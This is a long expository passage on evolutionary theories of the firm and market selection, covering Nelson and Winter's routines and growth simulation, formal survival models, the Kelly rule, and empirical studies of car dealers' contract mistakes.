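In textbook theory, a firm knows every technically possible production method perfectly and knows nothing about any other. In *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, the text of his 1967 talk, Winter (2004) objects that this theory describes a technology only by its list of ingredients. For a cake, these are eggs, flour, hours of oven time and hours of the cook's labour. The list is enough to work out what a cake costs, but someone who has it may still be unable to bake one. Even a recipe leaves things out, because it is easier to teach a person to "stir until thick" than to write down exactly how.

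In a car factory, nobody needs to know how to build the whole car. A worker sees a half-finished car arrive, tightens certain screws and passes it on, which is the next worker's signal to start. Nelson and Winter call a repeated pattern like this a routine. They use the word for both production methods and rules of thumb, such as setting the price at twice the cost.

A manager who orders an existing routine can roughly predict the result, but if he asks the research department whether advances in refrigeration could make popsicles cheaper, he can't predict what he will get, or when. Firms therefore depart from their routines through search, which is informed guesswork. Nelson's *Theorizing About Economic Change* gives the example of aircraft designers around 1930, who knew that the usual way of attaching wheels no longer suited faster planes. They disagreed about which of several alternatives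 was best, and only trials showed that retractable wheels were.

To explain when firms search, Nelson and Winter borrow Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A firm with acceptable profits keeps its routines. Simon's colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology had seen something like this in large companies, where standard procedures determined prices and output. Winter thinks running on "automatic pilot" can even be good management, since top managers have other things to attend to. Keeping routines also gives firms the persistence that the bakeries tossing a coin every January lacked.

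### The growth simulation

Nelson and Winter turned these ideas into computer models. Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, set out the steps of their model of economy-wide growth. Every firm makes the same good, whose price we can fix at 1. A firm has a stock of capital $K$ and a technique, defined by the capital $a_K$ and the labour $a_L$ that it needs for each unit of output. Each round runs as follows.

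1. Each firm uses all its capital, so it makes $K/a_K$ units and hires $a_L K/a_K$ workers.
2. The labour market sets the wage $w$, which is higher when firms want more workers.
3. Each firm earns a rate of return on its capital of
$$r = \frac{1 - w\,a_L}{a_K}.$$
4. A firm that earns at least 16 per cent keeps its technique. A firm that earns less searches in one of two ways, which the program picks at random. In local search, the firm may discover a new technique, and is likelier to find one that resembles its own. In imitation, it may find a technique that other firms use, with a probability proportional to that technique's share of output.
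5. The firm adopts what it has found only if it expects a higher return than it earns now. Its estimate may be wrong.
6. Capital grows by the firm's profit, less dividends and depreciation. A firm that makes losses shrinks.
7. Would-be firms with no capital search too. One that finds a technique promising more than 16 per cent enters with a probability of 25 per cent.

Here is one round for two firms when the wage is 1, dividends are a quarter of profit, and a tenth of all capital wears out (the numbers are illustrative).

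| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 100 |
| Capital and labour per unit of output | 2 and 0.60 | 2 and 0.76 |
| Output | 50 | 50 |
| Workers | 30 | 38 |
| Profit and rate of return | 20 (20%) | 12 (12%) |
| Dividends and depreciation | 5 and 10 | 3 and 10 |
| Capital next round | 105 | 99 |
| Search | None | Finds 1.8 and 0.73, expects 15%, adopts it |

Firm A doesn't look for a better technique, though one may exist. Firm B takes the first improvement it finds, although A's technique would have earned B 20 per cent. B does choose the higher of two returns, so the procedural claim is true of it, but only to a very small extent, because it compares just two options and found the second by chance.

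In the next round the firms want about 72 workers instead of 68, so the wage goes up. Suppose it rises to 1.05. A's return falls to 18.5 per cent and B's to 13. If the wage passes 1.13, A's return will fall below 16 per cent and A will start searching as well.

The wage also affects which discoveries firms adopt. Suppose B now finds a technique that needs 2.2 of capital and 0.67 of labour. B would have rejected it at the old wage, because it would have earned 15 per cent, the same as B's present technique. At the new wage it earns 13.5 per cent while the present technique earns 13, so B adopts it. The higher wage therefore moves the economy towards capital, as in Alchian's wage example, but here individual firms also change their techniques.

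### The fit to Solow's data

Nelson and Winter set up the model to represent the United States in the first half of the twentieth century, for which Robert Solow had published a famous analysis in 1957. Solow assumed that the whole economy has a production function, which gives the most output that any amounts of capital and labour can produce. Growth then has two sources: workers get more capital, or the function itself improves. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, $Y$ for output, $L$ for labour and $s_K$ for the share of income that goes to the owners of capital,

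$$g_Y - g_L = s_K\,(g_K - g_L) + g_A.$$

If output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, capital per worker grows by 1.5 per cent, and capital receives a third of income, then extra capital explains half a percentage point of growth. The remaining 1.5 points, $g_A$, count as technical change. This calculation assumes maximization, because capital's share of income, $s_K$, measures what extra capital contributes only if firms keep adding capital until the last unit just earns its cost.

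Nelson and Winter ran their simulation 16 times, once for each combination of high and low settings of four parameters. They compared the paths of output, capital, labour and wages with Solow's series and found a broad qualitative resemblance. The simulated economy had no production function and its firms did not maximize. They concluded that economists could not dismiss an evolutionary theory on the grounds that it cannot explain the behaviour of the whole economy.

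The resemblance is not strong evidence for their own theory either, since they had calibrated the model to this one set of data. It does undermine an argument for maximization, because two theories with different mechanisms account for the same trends. Silverberg and Verspagen add that an economy-wide production function can fit deceptively well even when the firms underneath are nothing like it. Part of the reason is bookkeeping. All income goes to either labour or capital, so $Y = wL + rK$, where $r$ is now the average return. Taking growth rates and rearranging gives

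$$g_Y - g_L = s_K\,(g_K - g_L) + \big[(1-s_K)\,g_w + s_K\,g_r\big].$$

This is Solow's equation with the bracketed term in place of $g_A$. It holds in any economy where the accounts add up, including the simulated economy.

Winter complains that economists often credit such successes to the orthodox theory alone. In one of his examples, an economist invites a sceptic to look for a hundred-dollar bill on the pavement. The sceptic won't find one, but people who only take obvious gains would have picked up any bills just as maximizers would. The theories differ more in what they predict about individual firms. In the simulation, good and bad techniques exist side by side, as they do in the industries where economists have measured productivity.

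### When contented firms reach the maximizing outcome

A firm that stops searching once its method is good enough may never find the best one. In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, Winter (1971) compared a selection model of this kind with the orthodox analysis of a competitive industry. The "remnant" is the few firms that never stop searching, and they can bring the whole industry to the orthodox result.

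Suppose that in the earlier example of firms with costs of 10, 9 and 8, nobody has yet discovered the cheapest method. The price then falls only to 9, where the surviving firms break even. If they are all satisfied with that, none of them searches for a better method, and the price stays at 9 for ever. But if even one firm keeps searching and finds the method that costs 8, it makes a profit and expands, which pushes the price below 9. The other firms then lose money and have to search too or close.

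If each restless firm has a 1 per cent chance a year of finding the method, a single firm has a 39 per cent chance of finding it within fifty years. With five such firms, the chance that at least one finds it is 92 per cent. The industry then stays where it is, because the restless firms keep searching but reject everything they find.

Besides meeting the conditions from Winter's critique, such as growth by profitable firms and a stable market, the restless firms must be able to afford to keep searching and have some chance of finding the best method from wherever they are. The growth simulation puts that chance in doubt, because its firms mostly find techniques close to their own and reject any that look worse. Like Alchian's grasshopper on a low rock, a firm can get stuck with a technique that is better than similar ones but not the best available.

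Copying can make this problem worse. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) models an industry of 100 firms that alternate between improving one decision at a time and learning from other firms. In one version, each firm has 32 yes-or-no decisions whose effects depend on one another, giving about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Single changes can reach up to 3,200 new combinations when all 100 firms differ, but only 32 when they have all copied the same leader.

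With only a few sellers, maximizing firms no longer produce competitive prices. *Evolving Rules* (2025) compares firms that choose their best output given what the others produced last time with firms that copy the most profitable output in the industry. Suppose two firms have unit costs of 30 and the price is 120 minus their total output. Two maximizers settle at 30 units each, with a price of 60 and profits of 900 each. If both firms are imitators instead, and one makes 36 units by mistake, the price drops to 54. That firm earns 864 and its rival 720. Both earn less than before, but the firm that made the mistake earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. Further mistakes of this kind push the price down to the competitive level of 30, where neither firm makes a profit. A firm that then cuts its output raises the price but earns less than its rival, so the rival doesn't copy the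 cut.

### Does the theory need routines?

Foss (2006), in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, argues that such a theory requires only that firms adjust slowly, not that they have routines. An industry evolves when its firms grow at different rates, and a firm can fall behind because its managers are biased or its factions are deadlocked. Foss complains that nobody has defined routines clearly, and suspects that evolutionary economists keep the concept because they think they need a counterpart to genes.

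Foss is right about firms that decline. Firm B's losses are the same whatever makes it slow to change. Firm A is a harder case because when it grows from 100 to 105, the model assumes that the new capital will work just like the old. A bakery that opens a second shop has to get new staff to make the same bread, and being slow to change doesn't explain how it does that.

In the discussion under Foss's post, Brayden King cites McDonald's, which keeps its quality consistent, down to the amount of ketchup on a bun, even though its workers come and go. Peter Klein asks how anyone could test for routines. If an economist replaced the whole workforce at once and the firm's behaviour changed, that would prove little, because the routines would have left with the workers. A better test is a firm that replaces its workers gradually, so that experienced workers train the new ones. If the firm behaves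 the same way after everyone who was there at the start has left, their personal biases can't explain it, though a written manual might.

Foss and Teppo Felin also criticized the theory for neglecting individuals. Winter replies that the 1982 book based its account of routines on personal skills, which become automatic with practice. He cites Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, who found in an experiment that when two people practised a task together, they stored their joint routine in procedural memory, the kind that holds skills. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, Nelson and Winter (2002) still describe behaviour as governed by skills and routines, which learning and selection shape.

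### Are routines like genes?

Nelson and Winter called routines "genes", and Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) try to make this precise in *The Firm as an Interactor*. They adopt a definition of copying with four conditions: the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles it, the information behind the resemblance comes from the original, and one thing becomes two. In their view, habits and routines meet these conditions. Firms play the role of organisms, because what happens to a firm in the market determines what happens to its routines.

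They also point out that habits are copied very differently from genes. A cell copies the gene itself, but a person who picks up a habit copies only the behaviour he sees, and his thinking may be quite different from that of the person he copies. Improvements the first person made along the way can also be passed on, which does not normally happen with genes.

This difference matters for selection arguments because imitation spreads firms' past behavior more reliably than it spreads how they would respond to a new tax. In the towns where both pricing rules gave a price of 80, a newcomer who copied that price could not tell whether the firm had maximized or had doubled its cost of 40, so he might copy a maximizer and end up with the markup rule.

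Selection may not even require accurate copying. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) concludes that it can begin with things that merely last for different lengths of time, if they also keep forming and the common ones have more influence on what forms next. Suppose firms stumble on two practices equally often, and one lasts ten years on average and the other two. The durable practice will make up five sixths of those in use without any copying, but its share will stay there. To take over, it has to become easier to acquire as it becomes more common, and imitation has this effect in the growth simulation.

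### Can the models be tested?

Silverberg and Verspagen admire the growth model but want evolutionary theory to produce its own results as well as match what orthodox theory already explained. They note that growth slowed in the 1970s and that the facts the model reproduced are now open to dispute. In *The Nelson and Winter Models Revisited*, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues reconstructed the 1982 models for use on computers, so others can at least examine how the models work.

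In Nelson and Winter's simulations, a few firms tend to come to dominate an industry even when all start out equal, because success makes further success more likely. This happens less when firms concentrate on imitation and more when technology advances quickly. Economists could test these predictions by comparing industries, although a theory of maximizing firms might predict the same pattern.

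When firms search is a sharper test of whether they satisfice or maximize. A satisficing firm that earns 20 per cent won't look for a better technique, even if one would be cheap to find, whereas a maximizer searches whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. Silverberg and Verspagen find the fixed threshold of 16 per cent somewhat peculiar, and in their own models firms become gradually more likely to imitate as their results get worse. But even if struggling firms search more, they could still be maximizing, because they may be further behind and have more to gain. The test would have to compare firms that have equally good opportunities but differ in how satisfied they are with their profits.

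## In formal models, do maximizing firms and investors drive out the rest?

Winter's objections imply several conditions that a market must meet before selection fills it with maximizers. From the late 1980s on, other economists built models simple enough to prove what happens when a market meets some of them. Whether Milton Friedman's claim holds in these models depends on where firms get their money, whether luck affects their profits and how many rivals they have.

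### Firms that live on their own earnings

Blume and Easley start with an economy that has no banks or outside investors. Each firm has one owner and buys its inputs with money kept from earlier sales. It sells its output one period later, and the owner then decides how much of the revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. Everyone forecasts next period's prices correctly. Some firms choose the production plan that earns the most from the money they have, and others follow a different rule.

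Let $\beta$ be an owner's discount factor, which is the weight he gives to consumption next period compared with consumption now, and let $R_t$ be the return on the last unit of money he invests in period $t$. Blume and Easley prove that owner $k$'s share of all the capital shrinks to nothing if there is another owner $h$ for whom

$$\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{\beta_k R_{k,\tau}}{\beta_h R_{h,\tau}} \to 0.$$

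An owner with a higher $\beta R$ gains more by postponing consumption, so his capital keeps growing relative to that of an owner with a lower $\beta R$. If two owners are equally patient, a maximizer drives out the other if the other's firm never earns more than his and repeatedly earns less by at least some fixed proportion.

The theorem provides half of what Friedman needed, but it only removes firms that keep falling behind. Winter's markup firms earn exactly what maximizers earn until a tax is imposed, so the theorem does not remove them before then. A firm that is the only producer of a good also survives, whatever rule it follows, because the price of the good would rise without limit as the firm shrank.

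Friedman also needed the economy as a whole to behave like the textbook economy of maximizers. It can fail to do so even when every firm maximizes. Suppose one firm uses labour to make mostly bread and another to make almost only butter, and people want the two in nearly fixed proportions. If the bread firm has too much capital, it makes too much bread and the price collapses. The firm takes a heavy loss and shrinks so much that there is too much butter the next year. In one version of Blume and Easley's example, a 10 per cent change in relative prices shifts the mix people buy by only about 3 per cent. The bread firm's share of the capital then alternates forever between about 36 and 79 per cent, while the efficient share is 54 per cent. If people are more flexible about the mix, the swings die out and the economy reaches the textbook outcome.

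With more firms, price swings can keep the less efficient ones in business. In another example, a unit of labour produces 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter at a bread specialist, and 0.05 of bread and 1 of butter at a butter specialist. Two other firms are less efficient. One of them produces 0.9 of bread and 0.15 of butter, while dividing the same labour between the two specialists would yield as much bread and more butter. Suppose, for illustration, that labour costs 4, that bread sells for 9 and butter for 1 in one year, and that the two prices swap the next year. If every firm reinvests everything, the result is as follows.

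| Firm | Revenue when bread is dear | Revenue when butter is dear | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread specialist | 9.10 | 1.90 | 8% |
| Inefficient firm | 8.25 | 2.25 | 16% |
| Merged specialists | 8.29 | 2.65 | 38% |

The specialist has the higher total revenue per unit of labour over the two years, 11 against 10.5, but capital compounds, and the loss from a very bad year outweighs the gain from a very good one. When the goods in Blume and Easley's model are hard enough to substitute for each other, only the two inefficient firms survive. An entrepreneur who then discovers the specialist's method and starts with a third of all the capital loses it. If the specialists merged, they would drive the inefficient firms out, but nothing in this economy makes them merge.

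If all investors forecast correctly, they solve this as Friedman would expect, by moving money out of bread before a bad year. But in that case nobody funds inefficient firms, so there are none for selection to remove. Selection matters only if some investors are wrong, and then a badly run firm lasts as long as its backers have money.

Investors who back an inferior technology may never run out of money. Blume and Easley describe two investors. The first always expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. The second always puts 87.5 per cent of his money into the bread technology and the rest into a butter technology that yields a fifth less than the best one. The first investor puts too little into bread, so bread earns high returns, and the second has most of his money there. Unless the first investor starts with more than 99.94 per cent of the wealth, the second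 goes on holding between 29 and 62 per cent of it, and the inferior technology stays in use.

The result in this example depends on how the first investor splits his money between the two good technologies. He expects both to pay the same, so he doesn't care about the split, and Blume and Easley choose one that makes him fall behind. With some other splits he wins. An investor who foresaw everyone else's mistakes would also win in their examples, but they think that assumes too much knowledge. Still, the example shows that the outside money Friedman saw as the exception may keep a badly run firm going indefinitely.

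### Firms that can go bankrupt

There is no luck in that economy. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study a firm whose earnings are random, with an average of $m$ a year and a variance of $s$. If it starts with capital $y$, has earned $X(t)$ in total by time $t$ and has paid out $W(t)$, its capital is

$$Y(t) = y + X(t) - W(t),$$

and it fails when this reaches zero.

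If such a firm maximized expected earnings, it would never pay its investors anything, because every payout brings failure closer. Dutta and Radner therefore define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later ones discounted at the rate of interest. They show that a firm maximizing profit in this sense pays out nothing while its capital is below some level $b^*$ and immediately pays out any capital above it. An extra unit of capital protects the firm against a run of losses, but this protection is worth less the more capital the firm has, and at $b^*$ keeping the unit is worth no more to the owner than paying it out.

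This policy guarantees that the firm will fail. Its capital never exceeds $b^*$, so there is always some chance that a long enough run of losses will wipe it out, and sooner or later such a run comes. A firm that instead pays out a steady amount $w$ below its average earnings can build up capital without limit. It has a probability of

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

of never failing.

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The profit-maximizing firm keeps 84 in capital and, starting from that level, lasts about 120 years on average. A cautious firm that starts with the same capital but pays out only 5 a year has an 88 per cent chance of surviving forever. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the maximizing firm keeps only 57 and, starting from that level, lasts about 28 years on average. So the theorem can matter a great deal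 in an industry with impatient owners, but it may matter very little in one whose products will be obsolete within a century.

Investors can still gain by financing the cautious firm. Discounted at 5 per cent, its payouts are worth about 94, which is less than the maximizing firm's 200 but more than the 84 that investors put in. If good projects are scarce, someone who has one needs to offer investors only what they could get elsewhere, and can give up the rest of the possible profit for safety. Dutta and Radner prove that some such firms get financed as long as projects differ enough in quality. If anyone could copy the best project instantly and without limit, every financed firm would have to maximize. When Dutta and Radner let new firms enter in every period, the cautious firms that never fail keep accumulating, and the maximizers' share of all firms goes to zero.

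A defender of Friedman could reasonably reply that somebody should buy the cautious firm for a little over 94 and run it so that it is worth 200. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of the model, but they accept that the threat of one may limit how much capital a manager can hoard, depending on what a takeover costs.

Dutta later found a result more favorable to profit maximizers. *Survival and the art of profit maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001) models two populations whose members meet at random. Members of one maximize their expected profit from each meeting, and members of the other maximize their chance of getting through it without going bankrupt. The cautious type always makes up more than half of the population and can approach all of it. But the profit maximizers hold at least half of the wealth, and their share can also approach the whole. Wealth matters more than the number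 of firms for predicting an industry's output, so by that measure the result supports Friedman's claim fairly well.

Real people sometimes behave like the cautious type. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had laboratory subjects draw earnings from a randomly changing cash reserve. They moved decisively towards the profit-maximizing policy when it also made survival likely, but when it made bankruptcy likely, they kept hoarding more cash than would maximize their earnings.

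### Why growth rewards the logarithm

The bread specialist's trouble was that its good and bad years multiply. The same arithmetic determines which investors last. If an investor reinvests everything and her wealth is multiplied by $G_1$ in the first round, $G_2$ in the second and so on, then after $T$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln G_t \;\to\; E[\ln G].$$

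Taking logarithms turns the product of an investor's returns into a sum. If the rounds are independent and identically distributed, the average logarithm converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers. Of two investors, the one whose returns have the higher expected logarithm will therefore almost surely hold a share of their combined wealth that approaches 100%, even if the other has the higher expected wealth in every round.

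Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds. An investor who always bets a fraction $f$ of her wealth on heads multiplies it by $1+f$ or $1-f$. Her expected gain per round is $0.2f$, which is highest if she bets everything, though she would then lose everything the first time the coin came up tails. Her long-run growth rate is

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f),$$

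and setting the derivative to zero gives $f = 0.2$. This is the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. The table shows what happens to an initial wealth of 100, where "typical" means that exactly 60 of the 100 tosses are heads.

| Fraction staked | Expected gain per round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
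| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 749 | 5,050 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 78 | 220,000 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | 3 | 1,380,000 |

Staking half gives a very high average return, but that average comes from a few people who get exceptionally many heads. Only about one in four of those who stake half are ahead after 100 rounds, and about one in forty after 1,000. The logarithm appears because wealth multiplies from round to round, whatever people's attitudes to risk. For the same reason, it also appears in biology, where organisms facing unpredictable seasons can hedge their bets.

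### When accurate beliefs win

In a market the odds are not fixed, since they depend on what everyone else buys. Suppose investors can buy tickets that pay 1 if the coin lands heads and others that pay 1 if it lands tails, and that they put all their wealth into tickets every round. Investor $i$ holds a share $x_i$ of total wealth and puts a fraction $a_i$ of it on heads. The price of a heads ticket is then the wealth-weighted average $p = \sum_i x_i a_i$, and if the coin lands heads, her new share is

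$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,a_i}{p}.$$

This is the replicator rule again, with $a_i$ in the place of fitness.

If two investors put $a_1$ and $a_2$ on heads and the true probability is $q$, the price cancels out of the ratio of their wealth. The logarithm of that ratio grows on average by

$$q\ln\frac{a_1}{a_2} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-a_1}{1-a_2}$$

per round. The best choice is $a_1 = q$, and it makes the expression positive for any other $a_2$. So an investor who splits her money 60/40 gains about 2 per cent a round on one who splits it 50/50. From equal wealth she needs about 230 rounds to own 99 per cent of everything, and by then the price of a heads ticket is close to its true value of 0.6.

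Blume and Easley proved a general version in 1992. An investor takes over the market if she saves at the highest rate and divides her savings according to the true probabilities, as they explain in their survey *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007). But a maximizer can still lose out to investors who follow rules that no rational person would choose. She may rank her options consistently and know the true probabilities, yet dislike risk too much or too little to divide her savings this way.

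Friedman does better when traders also choose how much to save. Alvaro Sandroni showed this for one kind of economy in 2000, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to many others. Markets have to be complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on every possible turn of events. Trade then leads any two traders to a point where, at each time $t$ and for each history of events,

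$$\frac{u_1'(c_1)}{u_2'(c_2)} = K\,\frac{\beta_2^t\,P_2}{\beta_1^t\,P_1}.$$

$u'(c)$ is what a little more consumption is worth to a trader who already consumes $c$, $P$ is the probability he gave to that history in advance, and $K$ is a constant. Suppose both traders are equally patient and only trader 1 knows the true probabilities. Along the history that actually happens, trader 2 keeps giving too little probability to the mix of events that occurs, so he sells his claims on that history cheaply and $P_2/P_1$ goes to zero. Since total output is limited, the equation can hold only if $u_2'$ grows without bound, which means trader 2's consumption goes to zero.

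The right-hand side doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, so those attitudes no longer affect who survives. Patience does affect survival, and a small difference in it can outweigh a fairly large mistake. In the coin example, a trader with a discount factor of 0.97 who thinks the coin is fair eventually drives out a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 who knows that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Cases in which traders both learn and differ in patience are harder, and *Comment on If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems about them.

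When markets are incomplete, a trader with accurate beliefs may still lose her wealth. Suppose optimists have bid up the price of the only asset available, and a well-informed trader has no way to bet against them. She sees that the return on saving is low, so she saves less. The optimists keep saving because they expect a high return. Over time she loses her wealth while they keep theirs, although she has made no mistake.

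Selection against inaccurate beliefs also requires a competitor. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, shows that a monopolist with inaccurate beliefs earns less but still makes a positive profit indefinitely, unless its beliefs are extremely wrong. If a competitor with accurate beliefs enters, the monopolist's profit almost surely falls to zero.

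### When firms can gain by hurting their rivals

Friedman's argument is strongest when each firm is tiny. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, assumes that firms choose their output at random when they enter, never change it, and leave once their accumulated losses exceed their profits. A new firm arrives every period, so eventually one happens to be close to the best possible. As firms become very small compared with the market and entry becomes cheap, nearly all the survivors have the best technology and produce the amount that maximizes their profit, even though none of them tried to.

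When a market has only a few firms, one can get ahead by making its rivals worse off. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm which gives up some profit may reduce its competitors' chances of survival by more than its own. He called such behaviour spiteful, though the firm needn't intend harm.

The earlier example of two imitating firms, whose price fell from 60 to the unit cost of 30, works this way. Suppose $n$ firms have the same unit cost $c$ and the price is $p = A - X$, where $X$ is their total output. Firm $i$ earns $(p-c)x_i$. If it maximizes its own profit, it expands until $(p-c) - x_i = 0$, because each extra unit earns $p-c$ but lowers the price of every unit it already sells. When all the firms do this, the price stays above cost by

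$$p - c = \frac{A-c}{n+1}.$$

If the firm instead maximizes its profit lead over the average of the others, it maximizes $(p-c)(x_i - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the others' average output. The derivative is $(p-c) - (x_i - \bar x)$. When all the firms produce the same amount, the second term vanishes, so the derivative is zero only if $p = c$. An extra unit still lowers the price, but this reduces every firm's profit equally and leaves the lead unchanged.

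The difference between the two outcomes shrinks as the number of firms grows. With $A - c = 90$, as in the earlier example, firms that maximize their own profit charge 30 above cost if there are two firms, 8 if there are ten and less than 1 if there are a hundred. Under the replicator equation, success always depends on doing better than the average. In a large population, a firm's own output barely affects what the others earn, so it can beat the average only by earning more itself.

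Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, shows that the outcome of that example holds for any number of imitating firms. As their random experiments become rarer, the firms spend nearly all their time at the competitive output, the one each would choose if it took the price as given. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proves this for a wider class of games. He also reports that imitators in such a market earn more than firms that, like Friedman's maximizers, choose their most profitable output given what the others produce.

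The theorem requires all firms to have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that it fails if costs differ even slightly, because the firms then spend some of their time at every output level they might all share. In their experiment with people, however, the competitive output was still a good prediction.

Vega Redondo's prediction that imitators compete their profits away may not hold for long. Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had groups of two or three people choose outputs for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. The players saw everyone's output and profit but not the formula that connected them. With two players, each would earn 10 per period at the competitive output, 40 if both chose their best output given the other's, and 69 if both produced the minimum.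 For about 50 periods they behaved like Vega Redondo's imitators and competed their profits away, as people had in earlier, shorter experiments. Output then fell past the level at which each would have earned 40, until the pairs were close to the largest joint profit. The players never learned what their best response was. They had stopped copying the most profitable player and had begun to match each other's output and to reverse any change that lowered their own profit.

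## Does competition remove mistakes in real firms?

Economists can decide which firms maximize in a model, but in a real market they usually see only what a firm did and what it earned. To call the firm's choice a mistake, they also need to know what the alternative would have earned. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, had this information for thousands of US car dealers and could also measure how much competition each dealer faced.

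### Car dealers and their bonus contracts

The dealers are independent businesses that sell one large manufacturer's vehicles. At the start of each year, the manufacturer offered them a choice of two bonus contracts. In 2017, the high-bonus contract cost $40,000 to join and the low-bonus contract cost $20,000. Both paid a bonus on every vehicle sold in a month, at a rate that depended on how the dealer's sales that month compared with its sales in the same month a year earlier.

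| Sales relative to the same month last year | High-bonus contract | Low-bonus contract |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | $0 | $0 |
| 95–100% | $100 | $50 |
| 100–106% | $200 | $150 |
| 106–120% | $500 | $350 |
| Above 120% | $600 | $400 |

After the fee, a dealer that sold 50 vehicles a month last year and sells 54 a month this year makes 284,000 dollars from the high-bonus contract and 206,800 from the low-bonus one. A tiny dealer that goes from 8 a month to 9 makes 14,000 dollars from the high-bonus contract and 17,800 from the low-bonus one, so it should take the low-bonus contract. A dealer whose sales are falling should take neither. In 2018 and 2019 the high-bonus contract had twice the fee and twice the bonuses of the low-bonus one, so any dealer that expected to profit from the low-bonus contract should have taken the high-bonus one, unless it wanted to avoid the extra risk.

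Huffman and colleagues used each dealer's actual sales to calculate what every option would have paid. In 20 per cent of 6,855 yearly choices, the dealer joined a contract that earned less than an alternative. These mistakes cost the dealers who made them 18,453 dollars a year on average. In 12 per cent of all choices, the dealer took the low-bonus contract when the high-bonus one would have paid more, and in another 7 per cent, it joined a contract when joining none would have paid more.

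Some of this is bad luck, since dealers choose before they know their sales. But luck can't easily explain the larger losses. The typical dealer who gave up between 50,000 and 60,000 dollars by taking the low-bonus contract would have needed to expect sales to fall by more than 27 per cent for that choice to make sense. Sales fell that much in only about one dealer-year in twenty.

The study measures competition within local media markets, the areas where dealers advertise and people shop for cars. For each market, it uses the sales share of the largest dealer, the combined shares of the top three and the top five, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. Five equal dealers give an index of 0.2, and a monopoly gives 1. Each calculation leaves out the dealer whose choice the study is trying to explain, because a jump in that dealer's sales would otherwise make its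 market look more concentrated and also change which contract was best for it. The sales data come from a single manufacturer, so the shares seem to leave out rival brands, which is a weakness in a measure of competition between car dealers.

In the most competitive twentieth of the sample, where the largest rival had about 4 per cent of sales, dealers chose the wrong contract 12 per cent of the time. In the most concentrated twentieth they did so 23 per cent of the time. Dealers in small, concentrated markets may differ in other ways, however, so the study also compares each dealer with itself in years when its market was more or less concentrated:

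$$\text{mistake}_{it} = \alpha + \beta\,C_{it} + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $C_{it}$ is the concentration that dealer $i$ faces in year $t$, $\mu_i$ absorbs everything permanent about the dealer, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever affected all dealers that year. When concentration is measured by the largest rival's share, $\alpha$ is 0.155 and $\beta$ is 0.176, so the predicted mistake rate rises from about 16 per cent under perfect competition to about a third under monopoly. The estimates have the same sign for all four measures, but only two are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

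Competition therefore seems to reduce mistakes, but many remain. In the most competitive quarter of the data, dealers still chose wrongly 17 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $18,231.

### Did the bad dealers leave or improve?

Alchian and Friedman would expect dealers who chose badly to lose ground to the others. If competition lowered the mistake rate that way, it should have no effect among dealers who stayed in business throughout. Huffman and colleagues excluded the 461 dealerships, 11 per cent of the total, that left the market during the three years, and the estimate of $\beta$ hardly changed, from 0.176 to 0.184. Dealers in more competitive markets also did not leave noticeably more often. The improvement came from dealers who changed their choices, and the researchers' best guess is that competition makes managers more attentive.

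The tables offer weak evidence of selection. Removing the dealers who left lowers the average mistake rate by a little over one percentage point, which implies that those dealers had chosen wrongly in roughly 40 per cent of their years in the programme. But failing sales could have caused both the exit and the mistake. A dealer whose sales are collapsing earns no bonus, and one that closes in June has already signed up for the year. Three years is also a short time for selection to work, so the study shows that learning was faster but doesn't rule out selection over a longer period.

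Dealers who had just entered the market chose wrongly 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for established dealers. The difference could reflect either learning or selection, because established dealers have had longer to learn and are also the ones who stayed in business.

### Supermarkets after a ban on 99-endings

A change in Israeli law let an economist observe from the start how firms learned to set prices. Shoppers pay too much attention to the leftmost digit of a price. Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *More Than a Penny's Worth*, found that customers of 25 US retail chains reacted to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were more than twenty cents. In 2014 Israel banned prices that were not multiples of 10 agorot (a tenth of a shekel), so supermarkets could no longer charge 4.99 shekels. They should have moved to 4.90, which keeps the 4 in front.

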